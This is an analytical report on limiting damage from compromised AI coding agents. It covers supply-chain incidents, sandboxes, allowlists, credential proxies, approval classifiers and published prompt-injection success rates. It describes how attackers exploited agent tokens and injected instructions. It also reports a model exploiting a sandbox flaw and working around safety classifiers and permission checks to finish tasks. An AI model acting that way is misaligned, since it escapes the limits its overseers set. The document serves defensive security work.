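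The case fits the pattern closely. The attacker used a credential that should no longer have worked to obtain one with far too much power, then used a build pipeline and a release channel to reach strangers' computers and cloud accounts. Revoking the master key in May would have blocked this route at the start.

Giving the agents a narrower token would probably have prevented the malicious release, but perhaps not the whole theft. The attacker collected the pipeline's secrets by adding branches to repositories, and an agent that proposes changes often needs permission to add them. A token limited to this work might therefore still have exposed the secrets of any repository it covered. But it could not have switched off the protection on the release process, and the attacker had failed to get that change approved by other means.

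The trifecta and the confused deputy do little to explain this case, because Jensen and Wang describe no step at which an agent read or obeyed the attacker's text. Even if the agents had refused every malicious instruction, the attacker would still have found the owner's token on the agents' platform.

Attackers had also published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, before the platform's key was exposed. LiteLLM's *Security Update* suggests that they had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, possibly with credentials stolen in an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner. The agent platform gave the October attacker a new way to reach LiteLLM's users, but the March attackers had done so without it.

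## Which limits on access reduce the damage

The agents on LiteLLM's platform only needed to propose code changes, but their token gave them control of every repository the company owned. Such a token violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An attacker who hijacks a program limited in this way can do little damage beyond that job.

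Developers find it hard to list the permissions a job needs in advance, because the agent may turn out to need a new package or a second repository. They therefore tend to grant more than the job needs, and stricter limits usually cause some legitimate work to fail or wait for permission.

### Isolating files and the network together

A sandbox applies least privilege on the developer's machine. The operating system enforces it, so a forbidden command should fail no matter what led the model to issue it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The same rules apply to any program that a command starts.

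Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without a network limit, a compromised agent could read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could tamper with the system around it and regain network access. Together, the two limits reduce data theft, keep the agent from erasing files outside the project, and make it harder for the agent to leave a backdoor on the laptop.

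Isolation does much less to protect the project itself. Anthropic warns in its current documentation that an agent with write access to a project can still alter the code, and that any network access can leak whatever the agent can read. Isolation also doesn't change what the agent sends to the model's provider, so it would not have kept passwords out of the session records in the Cursor case.

In its newer documentation, Anthropic says only that isolation reduces the impact of a successful prompt injection. This is more accurate than its 2025 claim that sandboxing would leave even a successful injection "fully isolated." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

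The phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 is a good argument for isolation. Researchers ran the malicious prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials 24 times. The model's own defenses had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections could have stopped the theft, though it does not report repeating the exercise with those limits on. There is also some evidence from real victims. In the Nx attack, almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because it was confined to the project folder.

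Isolation can also make an agent more convenient. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needed permission for actions inside the boundary. But isolation caused problems in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which uses a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). In the first version, the whole product was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

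Buyers often have trouble judging sandboxes. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document them thoroughly enough for him to know how much to trust them, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Restricting outbound connections

An agent with no network access cannot upload a customer list or download an attacker's program, but it also cannot download a package that the project needs. Most vendors therefore use an allowlist, a list of addresses that the agent's commands may contact.

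Approving a network address also approves everything a program can do there. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which Cowork must contact to work. Anthropic had treated its allowlist as a list of safe destinations, and it now recommends treating each entry as a grant of capabilities. It fixed the flaw by accepting only requests tied to the user's own session. The flaw was in a filter Anthropic had built itself, and the sandboxing software from outside suppliers did not fail.

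By that standard, some default lists are permissive. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists dozens of approved addresses, including package registries, code hosting sites and cloud services. A shorter list would be safer, but it would break more builds and someone would have to maintain it.

GitHub gives its Copilot cloud agent a firewall whose recommended allowlist covers mainly package and container registries. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer may learn of an attack that failed. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall covers only programs the agent starts through its command tool, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

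Network limits mostly reduce theft and remote control, and would not have prevented the local deletions that the Amazon Q attacker asked for.

### Credentials that the agent never holds

An attacker who controls an agent can't copy a key that is stored where the agent can't reach it. The web version of Claude Code therefore keeps the real GitHub token outside the agent's sandbox. Inside the sandbox, the agent has a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays requests to GitHub. The proxy checks that a push is going to the permitted branch, attaches the real token and forwards the request.

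A compromised agent could still push a backdoor to that branch. But it could not steal the token or use it on other repositories, and the attacker's access would end with the session. This arrangement mainly reduces lateral movement and later misuse, so someone still has to review the code.

Keys on a laptop are harder to protect this way because the developer's own tools need to read them. OpenAI lets Codex users block the agent from reading particular files, such as those containing secrets. Cursor added a setting in October 2026 that makes its agent ask before reading anything outside the project. Developers have to turn on these protections, and those most at risk may not know which of their files contain keys.

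The damage from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to and how long it works, as UNC6426's use of a two-day-old token showed. Location can also be restricted. After its October incident, Cursor expanded rules at its service providers, where possible, so that a stolen credential fails outside its intended location. This should help against a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere, but not against one already operating from the permitted network.

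Narrow credentials take more work to manage, because a team must decide what each one should give access to and replace it when the work changes. The evidence that they reduce damage comes mainly from the incidents, in which excess permissions repeatedly let intruders get further.

### Separating strangers' text from release systems

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do, which on most projects means posting a comment. David C credits the rule to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

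GitHub largely avoids the problem in its Copilot cloud agent by controlling what the agent reads. Only people with write access to a repository can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text from issues and comments. By default, build pipeline jobs do not run on the agent's code until someone with write access has reviewed it and approved the run. Whoever requested a change cannot give the required approval for the resulting pull request.

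These rules reduce the chance that an outsider's text leads to a malicious release. They are most inconvenient for open-source projects, where maintainers want to hand over the work of reading strangers' issues. Such a project can still use an agent to suggest labels if the agent cannot run commands and shares nothing with the release jobs. At Cline, the agent and the release jobs shared a build cache, which nobody had thought of as a permission.

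Splitting the work between two agents can create a new weakness. For example, one agent might read the issues and send a short summary to another that has more access. Anthropic warns that the second agent may trust this summary more than it would trust the original text, because the summary came from inside the system. The second agent should treat the summary with as much suspicion as the issue itself.

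### Redacting session records

Software can search a session record for anything that looks like a credential and remove it before saving the record. This would reduce the harm after a session ends, which neither a sandbox nor an approval prompt can do. The software can find keys with a standard format fairly easily, but it can easily miss an ordinary password in a configuration file. Cursor describes the credentials in its stolen traces as ones that "had not been redacted," which may mean it was already removing some.

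Redaction conflicts with David C's advice to log enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including a model's full input and output. David C gives this advice because attackers usually have to refine an attack, and their failed attempts can reveal them. But the same logs could expose passwords to a later intruder. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping its record of which tools ran and whether they succeeded for a long time, and deleting or redacting the full text much sooner.

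OpenAI's optional activity logs for Codex partly do this. OpenAI leaves the logs off by default and redacts users' prompts unless a company asks to keep them. The logs can still contain excerpts of the agent's tool output, so they need protection too.

### Fast revocation

Revoking a stolen credential limits how long the thief can use it, though it cannot undo the theft. The owner first has to know that the credential is exposed, and many Nx victims did not. The owner then has to find every copy of the authorization behind it, which the maintainer of mantine-datatable failed to do, and check that the old credential has stopped working, which Cline failed to do.

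Responding quickly to an incident can be disruptive. During its October incident, Cursor replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were stolen. It also shut down far more internal and customer-facing services than the evidence required, which interrupted some of its features. A company with fewer long-lived credentials would have less to replace.

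### Default settings in four products

Many developers never change an agent's settings, so the defaults determine which of these limits they have. The table shows the vendors' documented defaults. The Codex settings date from June 2026 and the Cursor settings from November.

| Product | Files | Network access for commands | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on a developer's machine | Optional sandbox limits changes to the working folder | Optional sandbox allows only approved servers | A classifier on most individual and team plans |
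| Codex, on a developer's machine | Changes limited to the workspace | Off | The user, for actions outside the sandbox |
| Cursor, on a developer's machine | Can read outside the project; sandboxed commands write mainly inside it | Addresses on Cursor's allowlist | A classifier, for most actions outside the sandbox |
| Copilot cloud agent | Can push to one branch | Firewall with an allowlist | A person, before pipeline jobs run and before merging |

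Codex has the strictest network setting of the four. OpenAI recommends starting it in read-only mode in a folder without version control, where a developer could not easily undo a bad edit. Codex and Cursor stop sandboxed commands from changing certain configuration files inside the project. This would make it harder for a compromised agent to leave a backdoor like Miasma's, although Miasma used stolen tokens to change repositories directly.

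Cursor's *Agent Security* says that commands need the user's approval by default, but its *Run Modes* says that the recommended default since May 29 has been Auto-review, which is more automatic. Auto-review runs commands in a sandbox when it can and sends most others to a classifier. Cursor's cloud agents run on dedicated machines and never ask for approval.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

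Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as an option on March 24. The mode became the default on several plans in August, and in late October Anthropic said it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps the following week. Auto mode's classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

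Anthropic based its case for the change partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

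The study participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work might do better. But they would have to do several times better to match the classifier. Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people do not read most permission prompts closely. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any program run, though auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

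Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

The main argument against auto mode is that the classifier can be wrong when nobody is watching. In the experiment, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the tester and the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic used the results to improve it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier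 fail.

A classifier that checks whether an action fits the user's wishes may also help little when an attacker has tricked the user into pasting the instruction. Anthropic's September system card reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a task.

Some users object to how companies introduce such modes. Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, complained that a checkbox in one of Cursor's approval prompts had changed the setting for all of his agent's actions. Cursor replied that the checkbox was an intentional nudge towards Auto-review.

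Auto mode is probably safer for the many developers who approve nearly everything, but it removes a useful check for those who read each command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Cursor calls its own run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary," and that description also fits Claude Code's classifier.

### How often models still obey an attacker

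Vendors now publish figures on how well their models resist prompt injection. The table shows results from 2026, mostly for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Published | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Coding in a restricted environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Operating a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
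| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the company Gray Swan | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, with attacks adapted to the model | 0.41% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | August | 72 scenarios, ten attempts each, in auto mode | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | The same scenarios, with Codex's automatic review | 5.83% |

VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, and Digital Applied (2026) did the same for Fable 5. The rate for Fable 5 was about a fifth of the 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic does not give a single rate in its September card, but it calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through something the model reads.

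Anthropic commissioned the August test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The attacks were new to every model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate rose to 19.03% when it ran with full access and no automatic review, while the Claude models averaged 0.09% with their permission checks bypassed. Most of Claude's advantage in this test therefore came from the models themselves, which left very few attacks for the classifier to stop.

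The comparison with OpenAI may already be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results and has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra is much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules. Jailbreaks are a related problem, but resisting them does not prove that a model can resist malicious text in a file.

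### Why a low failure rate still matters

The figure of 0.1% for Opus 4.7 means that one attack in a thousand succeeds. Suppose that every attempt has this same chance, that attempts are independent, and that nobody notices the failures and blocks the attacker. If *p* is the chance per attempt and *n* the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.001, the result is about 1% for ten attempts, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000.

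Anthropic measured 5–6% after 100 attempts, so the formula overestimates the risk in this case, presumably because real attempts are not fully independent. The difference is larger for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, where a 17.8% chance per attempt would make success almost certain within 200 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6%. Even so, repetition raised the success rate more than fourfold for Opus 4.6 and at least fiftyfold for Opus 4.7.

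An attacker can also try many agents once each instead of one agent many times. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious file and the average success rate is 0.1%, the attacker can expect to compromise about ten of them. This estimate assumes that the benchmark's success rate holds for the real attack, but not that the attempts are independent. If each compromised agent has access to only one project, the attacker can reach about ten projects, but if one of them has a token for publishing a popular package, the attacker may reach thousands more developers.

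### Resisting attacks or limiting their consequences

Developers can reduce the danger by training models to put the user's instructions first, marking outside text as data, and scanning that text for attacks. The recent figures suggest that this work has been very effective. It also helps where access limits cannot, because some jobs require dangerous access. For example, an agent whose job is to merge code has to be able to merge bad code, so its judgment matters.

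The NCSC's guidance assumes that models will sometimes fail. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a command in its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models lack that separation, so he argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls models "inherently confusable," a reference to the confused deputy.

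He advises relying more on fixed safeguards that constrain what a system can do, and less on keeping malicious text away from the model. He tells buyers to distrust any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. He says the job may not be suitable for a language model if an organization cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Anthropic, which publishes some of the best resistance figures, largely agrees. It says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and that the potential damage grows as agents gain access, even while failures become rarer. The practical disagreement is over how much extra access to give a more resistant model. Cutting either the failure rate or the damage per failure to a tenth reduces average losses equally, but only cutting the damage per failure makes the worst case smaller.

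If a model is harder to compromise, that is a good reason to let an agent using it take actions that people can undo, such as editing a project with copies elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason to give the agent access to a company's only backups, because the damage from one failure could be permanent.

### Which limits would have stopped the five attacks

The table matches the limits to the incidents. Its entries are judgments from the published accounts, since nobody can rerun the attacks.

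| Incident | Would probably have stopped it | Would have shortened or narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | A pipeline token that could not change the code | Narrow cloud keys on users' machines, if the deletion code had worked |
| Nx | A read-only token for the job that checked titles | Short-lived tokens limited to one repository, revocation on the first day |
| Cline | An issue-sorting agent that could not run commands | Revoking the right npm token on February 9 |
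| Miasma | No single limit; mandatory review for Red Hat, full revocation for mantine-datatable | Tokens that could change only one repository |
| Cursor | Redaction of credentials in session records | Credentials that worked only from approved locations |

Revoking the right token would have prevented the unauthorized release at Cline, even if the thief already had the token, because nobody used it for another eight days.

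Miasma is the hardest to match to a single limit on access because it entered different projects in different ways. Mandatory review at Red Hat, for example, would not have protected a developer who opened an infected repository. Limiting each token to one repository would have slowed the worm everywhere.

In the Cursor case, perfect redaction would have kept credentials for the company's internal services out of the session text, but the attacker would still have had the rest of that private text. Location limits are a less certain remedy because not every service offers them.

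Sandboxing only the coding agent would have done little in most of these attacks. The code in the Amazon Q release, the Nx malware and the fake Claude Code extension all started outside the agent, with the developer's own permissions. A sandbox would also have had to contain the editor, its extensions and the package installer. The attack on Cline is the likely exception, because the intruder's commands probably ran through the agent itself. In that case, a sandbox that kept the commands away from the build cache would have protected the publishing tokens.
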